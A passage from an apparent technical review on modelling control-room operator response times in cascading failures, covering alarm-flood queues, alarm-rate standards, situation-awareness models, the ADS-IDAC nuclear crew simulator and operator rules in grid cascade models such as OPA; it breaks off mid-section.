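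These response times, measured in seconds, do not apply to control rooms, where responses can take minutes. A driver who hears the alert usually knows what to do, can see the hazard, needs nobody's permission and has a car that responds almost at once. Control-room operators often have to find the cause among many readings, choose a procedure, consult colleagues and wait for the equipment to respond. Tasks differ in this way even within one profession. In the ORE data, nuclear crews needed 16 seconds to shut down a reactor by hand but 24 minutes to begin cooling it after a leak. Multiplying driving times by a constant would not correct for the difference, because driving experiments hardly measure diagnosis.

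### What makes operators faster or slower

Experience has a large effect in the Idaho data. In the tasks for which Park and colleagues found a fitting distribution for each group, students took about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as professionals. Training can also mislead operators. Before the 2010 fire at the H.B. Robinson nuclear plant in South Carolina, simulator sessions had taught the crew to expect an incorrect plant response, according to Boring and Gertman's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (2016).

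NRC lists other influences on the time required, including how recently the crew trained, whether the procedure fits the situation, the time of day and how long the staff have been on shift. Simultaneous events can add to the workload by competing for the same people. Two crews may also take different paths through the same procedure. Teams that share control need time to exchange information and obtain authorisation. Analysts have to use their own judgement to convert the items on this list into minutes. IMPRINT, a US Army tool that Boring and colleagues describe, instead multiplies a standard time for each task by factors for heat, cold, noise, fatigue and protective clothing.

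Methods differ even on what stress does. In the early Idaho model, stress widens the spread of response times. In HUNTER, it may make a task faster. In IDHEAS-ECA, time pressure raises the chance of a mistake without changing the response time. The choice of method can therefore determine whether a simulation predicts that pressure helps or harms.

Another problem with all the simulator data is that participants expect something to go wrong. In the driving meta-analysis, people responded faster if they had already been through one takeover in the same experiment. Each participant in the Idaho study worked through six scenarios in a session, and Park and colleagues suspect that learning affected their times. Being observed might also slow people down if they follow procedures more carefully than usual, but it is unlikely to make them slower to notice the first alarm.

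Even trained crews in a simulator sometimes miss a signal. Chang describes a training scenario in which one of 14 crews failed to notice that a cooling pump had stopped, although no other alarms had been showing just before. Records from such training show that crews miss signals mostly when no procedure requires them to look. Staff on a quiet shift must also notice the start of a cascade without such a prompt.

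A modeller who uses simulator times may therefore need to add a delay for detection. In the worked example, operators have 15 minutes to respond when the line is at 110 per cent load. If their median response time is 10 minutes, they are late in 25 per cent of cases. If they take five minutes longer to notice the alarm, they are late in half of cases.

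## Alarm floods and lost situation awareness in the operator model

A fixed allowance for noticing an alarm, such as the extra five minutes in the last calculation, does not account for how many other alarms are sounding. In a cascade, each failure sets off alarms, and an operator working through them takes longer to reach the one that requires action. In the meantime another component may fail and set off more alarms. Response time therefore depends on how far the cascade has gone and also affects how much further it spreads.

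A simulation that draws every response time from the same distribution leaves this feedback out, so its operator responds to the tenth failure as fast, on average, as to the first. To include it, the program must track at least one more quantity, such as the number of unhandled alarms or a measure of how well the operator understands the system. It updates this quantity at each failure and uses the new value to set the response time for the next race.

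There is evidence that accounting for operators' workload improves a simulation. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment with 74 participants in which vehicles waited longer for attention when their operators were busier. When the researchers added this measured relation to their simulation, it reproduced the data more accurately and made better predictions for other teams of vehicles.

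### An alarm flood as a queue

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them, so the simplest model of it is a queue. Suppose 20 alarms a minute arrive for five minutes and the operator clears two a minute. The operator clears 10 of the 100 alarms during the flood and needs another 45 minutes to clear the remaining 90. If the operator handles them in order of arrival, alarm *n* arrives after *n*/20 minutes and is reached after about *n*/2 minutes, so it waits about 0.45*n* minutes. The average wait is about 22 minutes, and the last alarm waits almost 45.

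Such waits can determine whether operators act in time in the earlier example of a line at 105 per cent load. In the next table, the operators still have a median response time of 10 minutes, but they begin responding only when they reach the line's alarm in the queue.

| Alarms ahead in the queue | Wait (minutes) | Time left (minutes) | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.6 | 9% |
| 10 | 5 | 17.6 | 17% |
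| 20 | 10 | 12.6 | 35% |
| 30 | 15 | 7.6 | 68% |
| 40 | 20 | 2.6 | 99% |

The first ten alarms add 8 percentage points to the risk, and the third ten add 33. A moderate number of extra alarms from one more failure can therefore cause operators who would usually respond in time to usually respond too late.

Ranking alarms by priority changes which ones wait longest. Industry guidance recommends that about 5 per cent of alarms be high priority, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low. If the 100 alarms have this mix and arrive evenly, an operator who always takes the most important one next reaches each high-priority alarm within half a minute. Medium-priority alarms wait about 3 minutes on average and low-priority ones about 27. The average over all 100 is still about 22 minutes, because the operator works no faster.

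This benefit shrinks if too many alarms have high priority. With a third of them in each class, a high-priority alarm waits nearly 6 minutes on average. Ranking can do harm if the decisive alarm has low priority, because it then waits about 27 minutes instead of 22. Engineers assign the priorities in advance and may not have foreseen the cascade in question.

In the queue, operators also deal with every alarm separately, but people in a severe flood do not. Liu, Noda and Nishitani report in *Human Model-Based Dynamic Evaluation for Alarm System in Chemical Plant* that 20 to 30 alarms a minute arrived for five hours before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. If operators handled two alarms a minute, even the lower rate would have left a backlog of 5,400 alarms, or 45 hours of work. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cites a 1972 study in which seven alarms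 came up at once. The skilled operator never appeared to use more than four, and often used only one. Some simulated nuclear crews likewise filter the information they receive. An operator who skips alarms may find the cause much sooner than the queue predicts, or miss it altogether.

### Alarm-rate thresholds

Process plants take most of their limits from ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of engineering users. The table combines figures from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) with the bands for a major upset that Liu and colleagues take from EEMUA. All these numbers predate the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

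| Alarms per operator in 10 minutes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| About 1 | Target for steady operation |
| More than 2 | Poor performance in steady operation |
| More than 10 | An alarm flood begins |
| Fewer than 5 | The flood ends |
| 20 to 100 after an upset | Hard to handle |
| More than 100 after an upset | Operators abandon the alarm system |

The guidance also sets a target of less than 1 per cent of the time in flood. In the worked example, the flood begins after about half a minute, with the eleventh alarm. Because the definition is based only on arrivals, not on the backlog, the flood ends about ten minutes after the last alarm arrives, when some 70 alarms are still waiting. The official end of the flood is therefore much too early for a simulation to restore the operator's normal response time.

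Real plants often exceed these limits. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommended peak of 10 alarms in 10 minutes with figures of 220 in oil and gas and 350 in the power industry. In Control Global's *User interfaces should empower operators*, Honeywell researcher Dal Vernon Reising says several manufacturers had seven to eight hours a month with at least 100 alarms in 10 minutes. Lloyd's Register's *Alarm management volume 2*, which covers 40 million alarm-related events on 11 ships, also found too many alarms during upsets.

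The evidence for these thresholds is weak. David Strobhar, a human factors engineer, says in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* that EEMUA's thresholds came mostly from consensus estimates and that ISA-18.2 essentially adopted the same numbers. A modeller should not treat ten alarms in ten minutes as the measured point at which people start to fail.

### Experiments on alarm response

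Two experiments at Louisiana State University used a simulated pipeline to find the alarm rate at which operator performance drops. In the first, reported in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2010), Uhack gave 39 volunteers ten scenarios, half with alarms listed by time and half with alarms grouped by priority. Performance dropped severely between 10 and 20 alarms in 10 minutes, and responses were significantly faster with the grouped display. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* adds that the participants were students and that their response times did not differ between rates of 1, 2, 5 and 10 alarms in 10 minutes.

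For the second experiment in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) recruited 25 working pipeline and refinery operators for one-hour runs at 15 to 30 alarms per 10 minutes. Response times differed significantly between the rates of 25 and 30. According to Chemical Processing, the operators took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, and a queue began to form at 30 alarms per 10 minutes. At that rate an alarm arrives every 20 seconds, so an operator who needs 26 seconds for each falls behind by about seven alarms every 10 minutes.

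The operators thus slowed down as the load grew, but the worked example fixes their rate at two alarms a minute. That rate is slightly cautious, since at 26 seconds per alarm the backlog would take 38 minutes to clear instead of 45. However, the participants only had to respond to alarms, whereas operators in a real upset also make calls and adjust equipment.

Professionals and students performed about equally at 10 alarms in 10 minutes, but at 20 alarms in the same period the professionals were about twice as fast. A modeller who compares the two groups only under light load would conclude that experience makes no difference.

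Grouping alarms by priority helped the professionals less than the students, and Buddaraju found no statistically significant effect on response time. The alarm mix may explain this. The students' alarms were split equally among the priorities, but only 5 per cent of the professionals' alarms were high priority, which left few important alarms competing for attention. Display design also matters. In *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, Datta (2014) tested three displays with 31 participants, who responded fastest with a revised version of the grouped display.

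In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. They divided the participants into four groups with different support tools. In the alarm-flood scenario, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor, and participants had to keep it under control for 18 minutes. The group with prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group without them, but had a longer "response time".

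In that scenario, the researchers defined response time as the time of the last action before the temperature spiked, so a longer time with prioritised alarms may mean that participants kept control for longer, not that the alarms slowed them down. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to first switch the cooling water to manual. A modeller who used the published response times as delays in a simulation could make prioritised alarms appear harmful when they had helped.

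Researchers also test alarm systems on simulated operators. The model by Liu and colleagues has a perceptual processor that reads the screen, short-term and long-term memories, a cognitive processor that diagnoses malfunctions, and a motor processor that moves the eyes and presses buttons. Its long-term memory links each possible malfunction to its symptoms. A symptom gets more weight if few malfunctions can cause it, and the weights also draw on questionnaires completed by expert operators. After an alarm, the simulated operator picks the malfunction most strongly linked to it and checks that malfunction's other symptoms one by one until the evidence passes a threshold.

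Every new alarm interrupts this search and sends the model back to its first step, but the alarm also rules out malfunctions that could not have caused it. More alarms can therefore speed up or delay a diagnosis, whereas in a queue they only add work. Liu and colleagues say that diagnosis usually takes under a minute and conclude that alarms should average fewer than 10 a minute. That limit is ten times EEMUA's and more than three times the rate at which a queue formed for the Louisiana professionals, so the simulated operator seems too fast to use in a cascade simulation without adjustment.

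### Three models of lost awareness

Operators can also respond late when few alarms are waiting, as the Ohio operators did in 2003 after their alarm system failed. To represent this, a model needs a measure of situation awareness, meaning how well the operator's picture of the system matches its real state and likely next state.

*Assessing the impact of insufficient situation awareness on power system operation* (Panteli, Crossley and colleagues, 2013) uses a Markov model for grid control rooms. Such a model moves between a limited number of states with set probabilities. This one takes the operators' level of awareness and the state of the information infrastructure, which delivers data to the control room, and calculates the probability of a blackout. The researchers illustrate this on a standard test grid of 24 nodes.

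A reduced version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Operators' awareness is either adequate or insufficient, and the infrastructure either works or does not, which gives four states. Operators lose awareness after 10 hours on average and regain it in 15 minutes if the infrastructure works, but in two hours if it has failed. In the long run, they lack awareness 2.4 per cent of the time with working infrastructure and 17 per cent without it. If a line fails at a random moment, operators are therefore about seven times as likely to be unaware when the infrastructure has failed as when it works. To add feedback from the cascade, a modeller can make the loss of awareness more likely with each further failure. A test grid can illustrate such a calculation but cannot confirm the probabilities, because it has no operators to observe.

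Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, express lost awareness as a delay. They wanted to know how many drones one person can supervise. An earlier formula divides the time a drone can safely go without attention (NT) by the time the operator needs to deal with it (IT) and adds one. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time (WT) to the denominator:

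capacity = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

The waiting time is the time a drone spends in the queue while the operator deals with other drones, plus the time lost because the operator has not realised that the drone needs attention. If a drone can go 10 minutes without attention and then needs two minutes of it, the original formula gives a capacity of six drones. An average wait of three minutes reduces the capacity to three.

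To measure the waits, the researchers had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. In the model, each drone is either running acceptably, waiting or receiving attention. Waits due to lost awareness averaged 264 seconds and made up 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. Including both kinds of wait lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of automation.

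The smallest drop came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected. Automation that recommended schedule changes did worse than expected, because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed help. These comparisons involve only three people per version. Still, the results suggest that a model that includes only an alarm queue could omit most of the delay. The figures do not apply directly to control rooms, partly because the drone missions ran several times faster than real time.

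*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents the third model, which estimates the probability that a nuclear operator's awareness is adequate during an accident. A Bayesian network links variables through tables that give the probability of each variable's state for every combination of the states that influence it. A dynamic network repeats this over successive periods, so that one period's state affects the next. Chen and colleagues identified 11 influences on operators' awareness, including training, teamwork and available time, from 212 reports of events at Chinese plants. During the accident, the model updates stress from changes in skin conductance and attention from changes in pupil size, and keeps the other influences fixed.

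The researchers ran the network for ten periods of a simulated steam generator tube rupture lasting about 25 minutes. The probability of adequate awareness fell only from 0.778 to 0.762, which would have very little effect on response time. If operators who lack awareness notice an alarm five minutes later, their chance of being late rises from 25 to 50 per cent, as in the earlier example. Weighted by the network's probabilities, the overall chance of being late is then about 31 per cent at both the start and the end of the accident. Either awareness hardly declines in such an accident, or the network is not sensitive enough to detect the loss.

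Chen and colleagues compared the network's output with tests of 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators. At four points in the accident, the output was within about 2 per cent of the participants' scores on questions about the state of the plant. This is weaker evidence for the network than it seems, because the scores barely changed either, from 0.791 to 0.778. A model that kept awareness at its starting value of 0.778 would have had an average error of 0.006, compared with 0.016 for the network. The network's output also did not differ significantly from the operators' ratings of their own awareness, but with so few data points the test could have missed even a sizeable difference.

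### Whether awareness can be measured

Nobody can observe situation awareness directly, so its parameters in a model may only reflect the modeller's opinion. For the nuclear network, five specialists rated the influences in each event report, and the probability tables came from experts' judgements of how important those influences were relative to each other. The network's finding that training and stress are the main causes of lost awareness may therefore partly reproduce the experts' own weights. Chen and colleagues also chose reports that mentioned errors of perception or comprehension, so the reports cannot be used to estimate how often operators stayed aware under the same conditions.

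Probe questions provide a partial answer. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulator and asks the operator, for example, whether a certain pressure is rising. The simulator's records show whether the answer is right, so the score does not depend on anyone's opinion of the operator. However, the experimenter's choice of questions affects the score, and a question may draw the operator's attention to something overlooked. Freezes also have to be rare, and Chen and colleagues used two in each run. Self-ratings avoid the interruption, but operators may not know that they have missed something important.

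Eye tracking records an operator's gaze continuously, without asking questions. If an operator never looked at a reading, and no colleague mentioned it, the operator cannot have known its value. But an operator who did look at it may still have misunderstood it. Pupil size is even harder to interpret, because it also changes with the light. Using several methods together can expose such errors. The formaldehyde experiment in Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, combines probe questions, self-ratings and eye tracking. The 2025 paper from the same experiment notes that operators may find eye trackers too intrusive for daily work. It therefore tries to predict errors from control-system logs, which record the alarms an operator acknowledges and the displays they open.

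A cascade simulation may not need to measure awareness, because whether the operator acts in time depends only on the delay. Cummings and Mitchell counted awareness as lost whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing. Some of those operators may have been thinking about the problem, but that would not change the measured delay. Donmez and colleagues use the more neutral term "attention inefficiencies" for such waits. A modeller can use measured delays without knowing their cause, as long as the control room stays the same. To predict the effect of a new alarm display, the modeller must know the cause, because a better display can help an operator who has not noticed the alarm but may do little for one who has misunderstood it.

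## Nuclear accident simulations with a simulated control-room crew

Some nuclear risk analysts try to include the causes of delay by simulating what crew members see, what they conclude and what they do next. In principle, the response time is then a result of the simulation instead of an input. Their method, dynamic probabilistic risk assessment, simulates the plant, equipment failures and human actions together over time. Henneaux and colleagues use the same method for blackouts.

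### Fixed and dynamic event trees

A conventional risk assessment uses event trees that analysts draw in advance. Each tree starts with an initiating event, such as a loss of cooling water, and continues with a fixed series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the backup pump started and whether the crew opened the valve in time. Multiplying the probabilities of the answers along a path gives the probability of that outcome. The analyst must decide beforehand what "in time" means, often from a few plant calculations that represent many similar accidents.

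The program builds a dynamic event tree while the simulation runs. Whenever a piece of equipment or a crew member could behave in more than one way, the program saves the state of the plant and the crew, follows one alternative, and later returns to the saved state to run the others. Each branch has its own probability and timing, so the same pump may start after 3 minutes in one branch and after 12 in another, when the reactor is hotter.

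The separate clocks matter because an early action can change the deadline for a later one. *A Predictive Model of Nuclear Power Plant Crew Decision-Making and Performance* (Coyne, 2009) analysed how real crews on the Halden simulator handled a complete loss of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor through the steam generators. Shutting the reactor down eight seconds earlier gave a crew about eight more minutes before it had to switch to an emergency cooling method, because a reactor at full power quickly boils away the remaining water. Stopping the main coolant pumps ten minutes later shortened the available time by about five minutes, because the pumps add heat while they run. A fixed tree with a single time available would give quick and slow crews the same deadline.

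### How ADS-IDAC simulates a crew

ADS-IDAC combines the Accident Dynamics Simulator, which builds the event tree, with a crew model called Information, Decision, and Action in a Crew context. Coyne's dissertation describes version 2, and NC State's web page *ADS-IDAC* (2020, updated September 2026) describes version 5.

In version 2, a plant simulator calculates temperatures, pressures and flows in steps of 20 to 50 milliseconds. Every half second to one second, the program pauses the plant and goes through the same routine:

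1. It updates the readings and alarms on a simulated control panel and applies any equipment failures.
2. It carries out the actions that the crew chose at the previous pause.
3. Each crew member takes in information and decides what to do next.
4. It saves any new branches and checks whether the run should end.

The crew has two members. The decision-maker reads the procedures and gives orders, and the action-taker operates the controls and reports back. If the action-taker is busy, the next order has to wait. Version 5 adds an adviser.

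The simulated operators know only what they have perceived. The panel has about 200 indicators and 100 alarms, but each operator regularly checks only a short list of them. The maximum length of the list is

*N* = *N*₀ (1 − γ₁*L*)(1 − γ₂*C*),

where *L* is the operator's information load and *C* is the perceived severity of the plant's condition, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The analyst sets the other values. With an *N*₀ of 20 and both γs at 0.05, an operator who scores 8 on both scales can monitor only seven items. When the list is too long, the operator drops the items that seem least relevant to the current diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis can hide the evidence against it. Operators may also rely on a remembered reading that is out of date, and the analyst can make a reading appear too high or too low.

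A third score, time load, rises as a reading approaches a limit. All three scores change during the accident. In a simulated steam generator tube rupture, information load peaked during the burst of alarms after the reactor shut down and fell when the crew paused for a briefing. An alarm flood therefore gives these operators more to process, as in the earlier queue model, but also reduces how much of the plant they monitor.

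The operators can wait and watch, respond from habit, follow a written procedure or reason from their knowledge of the plant. Each habit is a rule, such as opening a valve further if a water level is low and the pump is running. The program diagnoses events by comparing the symptoms an operator has perceived with a table that links 25 kinds of event to ten symptoms. Each step of a written procedure contains an action, the expected result and a fallback if that result does not appear.

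### Branching and pruning

The simulation branches when equipment may fail or recover, or an operator may skip a step, choose a different control setting or act at a different time. Operators are more likely to skip a step if time load is high or the step seems irrelevant to their diagnosis.

The analyst supplies a probability distribution for the timing of an action. The program divides it into slices of equal probability and creates one branch for each slice, at the slice's average time. Coyne fitted such a distribution to the time real crews took to stop the coolant pumps after the reactor shut down. With five slices, the program creates branches at 382, 471, 603, 820 and 1,440 seconds, each with a probability of 20 per cent.

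Each branch then has a fixed delay, which brings back the problem described earlier. If the crew must act within 1,400 seconds, only the last branch is late, so the tree gives a 20 per cent chance of lateness, compared with 8 per cent from the distribution. With a deadline of 1,800 seconds, no branch is late, although the distribution gives a 3.4 per cent chance. More slices reduce the error but quickly enlarge the tree. Even three branches at each of ten points produce 59,049 sequences.

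To keep the tree manageable, the program ends a sequence when it reaches a time limit, when its probability falls below a cutoff or when the plant reaches a chosen condition, such as overheated fuel. A cutoff can hide risk, because a thousand sequences with a probability of one in a million each add up to one in a thousand. Version 5 keeps the sequences ended by the cutoff in the results, so the analyst can check their total probability.

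For each sequence, version 5 records the outcome, its probability and the main events. It also records how the panel readings, the operators' scores and their confidence in each diagnosis changed over time. An analyst can use these records to trace a late action to a missed alarm, a wrong diagnosis or slow progress through a procedure. Coyne considered the probabilities in version 2 too poorly calibrated for more than qualitative use. Version 5 calculates failure probabilities for 14 crew activities from ten influences, such as stress and task complexity.

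### Simulating the Three Mile Island accident

In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open after the reactor shut down, and coolant escaped. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, and raised the water level there. The operators concluded from the high level that the circuit held too much water, so they cut back the emergency injection of coolant. The core was badly damaged.

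Coyne simulated the same failures with three crews. One followed written procedures, and the other two relied on their own reasoning. For one of these two, Coyne also made the margin between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point always appear safe. The table gives the times in minutes after the turbine stopped.

| Event | Real accident | Procedures | Own reasoning | Own reasoning, false margin |
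|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency injection starts | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Crew stops first injection pump | 4.5 | 28.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Crew stops second injection pump | Reduced its flow at 4.5 | Never | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Crew restores water to steam generators | 8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Crew stops coolant pumps | 73 and 100 | Never | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Crew restores injection | 220 | Not needed | 25 to 28 | Never |

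Both crews that relied on their own reasoning stopped the first injection pump about a minute earlier than the real operators. The later times are less comparable because the simulated plant had a different design. The crew with accurate information restarted injection after about 25 minutes, when the margin to boiling had shrunk. Coyne did not enter that delay as an input; it resulted from the plant's behaviour and the crew's rules. The crew with the false margin did not restart injection during the run of about an hour, and the water level in the reactor kept falling. A simulation that drew response times from a fixed distribution would treat these two crews alike.

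Coyne chose the crews' rules and imposed the false margin 30 years after the accident. The runs therefore show that the model can reproduce the operators' mistake, which is much easier than predicting it.

### Simpler crew models and the cost of a run

HUNTER, the Idaho software described earlier, has a much simpler virtual operator. One part of the program holds the procedure, another the state of the plant and a third the operator's condition, such as stress or fatigue. Repeated runs with randomly drawn task times give a distribution of completion times and an estimate of how often the operator fails. Drawing these times takes very little computing, so the computing time for a run depends mainly on the plant model. HUNTER does not model the operator's understanding of the plant, so it cannot simulate a misunderstanding. To reproduce the mistake at Three Mile Island, an analyst would have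 to write it into the operator's instructions.

MCDET, from the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, combines event trees with Monte Carlo simulation. It creates branches for events that either happen or don't, such as a valve sticking, and draws continuous quantities, such as the time of a failure, at random. An add-on, the Crew Module, generates sequences of human actions with their times. In *IDPSA approach to assess the potential of a thermally induced steam generator*, Kloos used MCDET and the Crew Module with a plant simulator to study whether heat could rupture steam generator tubes during an accident. Kloos generated 100 event trees with different values for uncertain inputs, including the failure probabilities of valves and 22 parameters of the plant simulator. Differences between the trees show how strongly the results depend on these inputs, but generating 100 trees takes roughly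 100 times as much computing as generating one.

In 2009, ADS-IDAC ran only slightly faster than real time. Coyne estimated that a full tree for the simpler of two feedwater accidents would contain more than 1,000 sequences and could take over 30 days on one computer, so Coyne explored only three or four kinds of branch at a time in the dissertation. According to NC State, version 5 generates about 35,000 sequences of a one-hour tube rupture in 51 to 59 minutes on a computing cluster, using 512 to 768 parallel processes. That is roughly 45 to 80 seconds of processor time per sequence. Version 5 needs less time partly because it restarts each sequence at its branch point.

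Preparing the inputs still takes a lot of work. The NC State page describes a plant model as hundreds of hand-edited text files that refer to one another. The group has written a separate program to find errors in them.

### Comparison with real crews

Coyne first calibrated ADS-IDAC with the Halden tube-rupture experiments. Five branching events were enough to reproduce the main differences between two of the crews. In a harder test, Coyne predicted, before seeing the results, how the crews would handle a loss of feedwater. In the simple version, the crews could not restore any feedwater. In the complex version, a weakened pump could still supply some, but two water-level gauges gave false readings.

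Coyne published the timing distributions assumed for the predictions and those later fitted to the crews' times. The table gives the medians and 95th percentiles calculated from these distributions, in minutes.

| Interval | Median, predicted | Median, observed | 95th percentile, predicted | 95th percentile, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown to stopping the coolant pumps, simple version | 8.5 | 10.0 | 12.1 | 27.0 |
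| The same interval, complex version | 8.5 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 27.1 |
| Stopping the pumps to lowering reactor pressure, complex version | 5.0 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 19.4 |

The predicted medians were 15 to 31 per cent too short. For slow crews, at the 95th percentile, the predicted times were less than half the observed times. The observed 95th percentiles are uncertain, though, because they come from at most 14 crews.

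Some of the timing errors came from the plant model. In the simple version, the crews had to switch to emergency cooling when the water level in two steam generators fell below 12 per cent. The simulated gauges showed that level about ten minutes too early because they were calibrated differently from Halden's. The simulated crew therefore acted too early, even though it followed the same rule as the real crews.

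The model was better at predicting what crews would do. Coyne correctly predicted that some crews would shut the reactor down before the automatic system did, some would fail to block an unwanted safety signal, and some would not open the relief valves properly. Coyne also predicted that crews might skip the step for stopping the coolant pumps. Several crews did stop the pumps late, but this was because they had started the procedure late, not because they had skipped the step.

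The model also did not reproduce several behaviours of the real crews. Some crews waited a long time between starting emergency injection and opening the relief valves, although cooling required both. Others closed steam valves without being instructed to, or worked on several procedure steps at once. In the complex version, the simulated crews used the weakened pump to refill the steam generators, but no real crew did, even when conditions allowed it. Coyne suggests that the real crews may have held back because cold water could damage the hot equipment and the reactor already had another source of cooling.

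Coyne then revised the plant model and the simulated crew's rules, and the simulation then matched the main behaviour of the real crews reasonably well. This match is weak evidence, because Coyne had already seen the data and could choose from a very large number of sequences to match each crew. NC State still describes validation as ongoing and advises users to check results independently.

### A common test case

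Researchers usually demonstrate these methods on different accidents and plant models. For example, *Identifying the dynamic effect of manual responses* (Park and Kim, 2024) covers a tube rupture, while Kloos studies tubes that fail from heat. If two studies' results differ, it is hard to know whether the method or the test case is responsible.

*Development of a Station Blackout Benchmark Case Study*, which O'Leary, Nassar and colleagues presented at the PSAM 18 conference in July 2026, proposes a shared benchmark case. A reactor loses all alternating-current power and has to rely on a steam-driven pump and on batteries that last between two and eight hours. Power may return at any time. Operators can shut down the reactor, close the main steam valves, start the pump and, once power is back, start emergency core cooling. Each of these four actions replaces an automatic response that has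 failed.

For the steam-driven pump, diagnosis time follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 365 seconds and a σ of 0.57. Both numbers come from the EPRI method described earlier. EPRI's table has no entry for this pump, so O'Leary and colleagues used the median for another action they expected to be about as complex. With these values, 5.7 per cent of crews would still have no diagnosis after 15 minutes and 0.3 per cent after 30.

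The crew may also forget to start the pump. This is 2.5 times as likely when the water in the reactor is close to the top of the fuel, because O'Leary and colleagues assume extreme stress at that point. Stress does not change the time needed for diagnosis.

The benchmark should help researchers compare how efficiently different methods explore the same set of events. It is less useful for comparing crew models, because it prescribes how operators behave and includes no data from real crews. It also covers only actions that operators delay or omit, whereas the decisive mistake at Three Mile Island was a deliberate action, reducing the injection of coolant. Predicting such mistakes is a main purpose of ADS-IDAC. O'Leary and colleagues describe the benchmark but do not yet compare any methods on it. They also give detailed probability models for only some of the events, so research teams would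 have to agree on the rest before comparing results.

### Whether a detailed crew model is worth its parameters

A lognormal distribution of response times has two parameters, while the diagnosis table alone in ADS-IDAC has 250 cells, which Coyne filled using simplified estimates and judgement. Each operator also needs alarm thresholds, memory settings, problem-solving preferences and many rules. The Halden experiments that Coyne used provided at most 56 runs, from 14 crews that each faced two versions of two accidents. Critics can reasonably object that such a model has more parameters than the available data can determine.

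More runs of the same kind would not fully solve this problem, because different settings can produce the same delay. A crew may act late because it was slow to recognise the trouble, held a long briefing or read the procedure slowly. The Halden logs recorded plant readings, alarms and control movements, but not when a crew opened a procedure or held a briefing. Coyne therefore had to infer those times from the actions that followed.

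Defenders of detailed models can reply that delays measured in one situation apply only to similar ones, whereas a model of what operators perceive and believe can be run for an accident that no crew has faced. It can also show which missing or misleading reading would matter most. In the Three Mile Island runs, for example, the simulated crew responded in 25 minutes, but changing one perceived value meant that it never responded.

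The blind test supports this reply for the kinds of action crews might take, but hardly for their timing. Coyne entered the delays in the table above as pauses in the procedure to represent briefings, unexpected delays and the crew's general pace, so they did not result from the simulated operators' thinking. For these intervals, ADS-IDAC relied on an assumed distribution, just as a much simpler model would. A modeller could therefore use a detailed crew model to find situations in which a well-meant action does harm, and then time real crews in those situations on a training simulator.

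Such experiments would need observers as well as logs. Coyne reproduced the plant's behaviour in one Halden run by making the simulated crew leave one coolant pump running, as if it had skipped part of a step. Halden staff later explained that the real crew had deliberately stopped the other two pumps before starting the procedure, and stopped the third at the step that required it.

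## Rules for operator action in power-grid cascade simulators

Crew models as detailed as ADS-IDAC are hard to use for power grids, because a cascade can involve several control rooms at once and a risk estimate may need thousands of runs. Li and Le Blanc (2020), in *Approaches to Human Performance Modeling of Electric Grids Operators*, review cognitive models, task analysis and human reliability analysis as ways to represent grid operators, and recommend a method intended to be practical for large grids. Most cascade simulators that include operators represent them with a short rule for dealing with overloaded lines. The simplest rule assumes a perfect operator, and others add delay, missed overloads, stress and harmful actions.

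### The perfect operator in OPA

Dobson, Carreras and colleagues developed OPA, a widely used cascade model, in the early 2000s. Anghel and colleagues describe its cascades as essentially instantaneous. Overloaded lines fail at random, their power shifts to other lines, and the program calculates the best response to the new situation. To do so, it minimises

*C* = Σ |Δ*G*ᵢ| + 100 Σ *S*ⱼ,

where Δ*G*ᵢ is the change in the output of power plant *i* and *S*ⱼ is the load shed at node *j*, both in megawatts. The solution has to meet four constraints. Each plant must stay between zero and its maximum output, no node can lose more load than it has, every line must stay within its rating, and total generation must equal the remaining demand.

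The weight of 100 on load shedding makes it a last resort. Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts and receives 120 over a line rated for 100. A local plant supplies the other 30 and could supply 45. Shedding 20 megawatts of load would relieve the line, with a weighted total of 2,020 including the matching cut at the distant plant. The optimal response is to raise the local plant by 15 megawatts, lower the distant plant by 20 and shed only 5, for a total of 535.

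The simulated operator in OPA sees every flow on the grid, makes no mistakes and acts instantly, and the power plants respond at once. Its rule treats all plants as equally expensive to adjust and all customers as equally important. A real operator could notice and correct a falling voltage, but OPA's cannot, because the model uses a linear approximation of the power-flow equations that holds voltages constant.

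Even so, operators could do better than the rule, because it minimises the cost of the present correction and ignores the risk of the next failure. A cautious operator might shed more load now to leave lines further below their ratings.

### Disconnecting, overlooking or redispatching

Anghel and colleagues keep the optimisation but make it only one of three possible responses to an overload:

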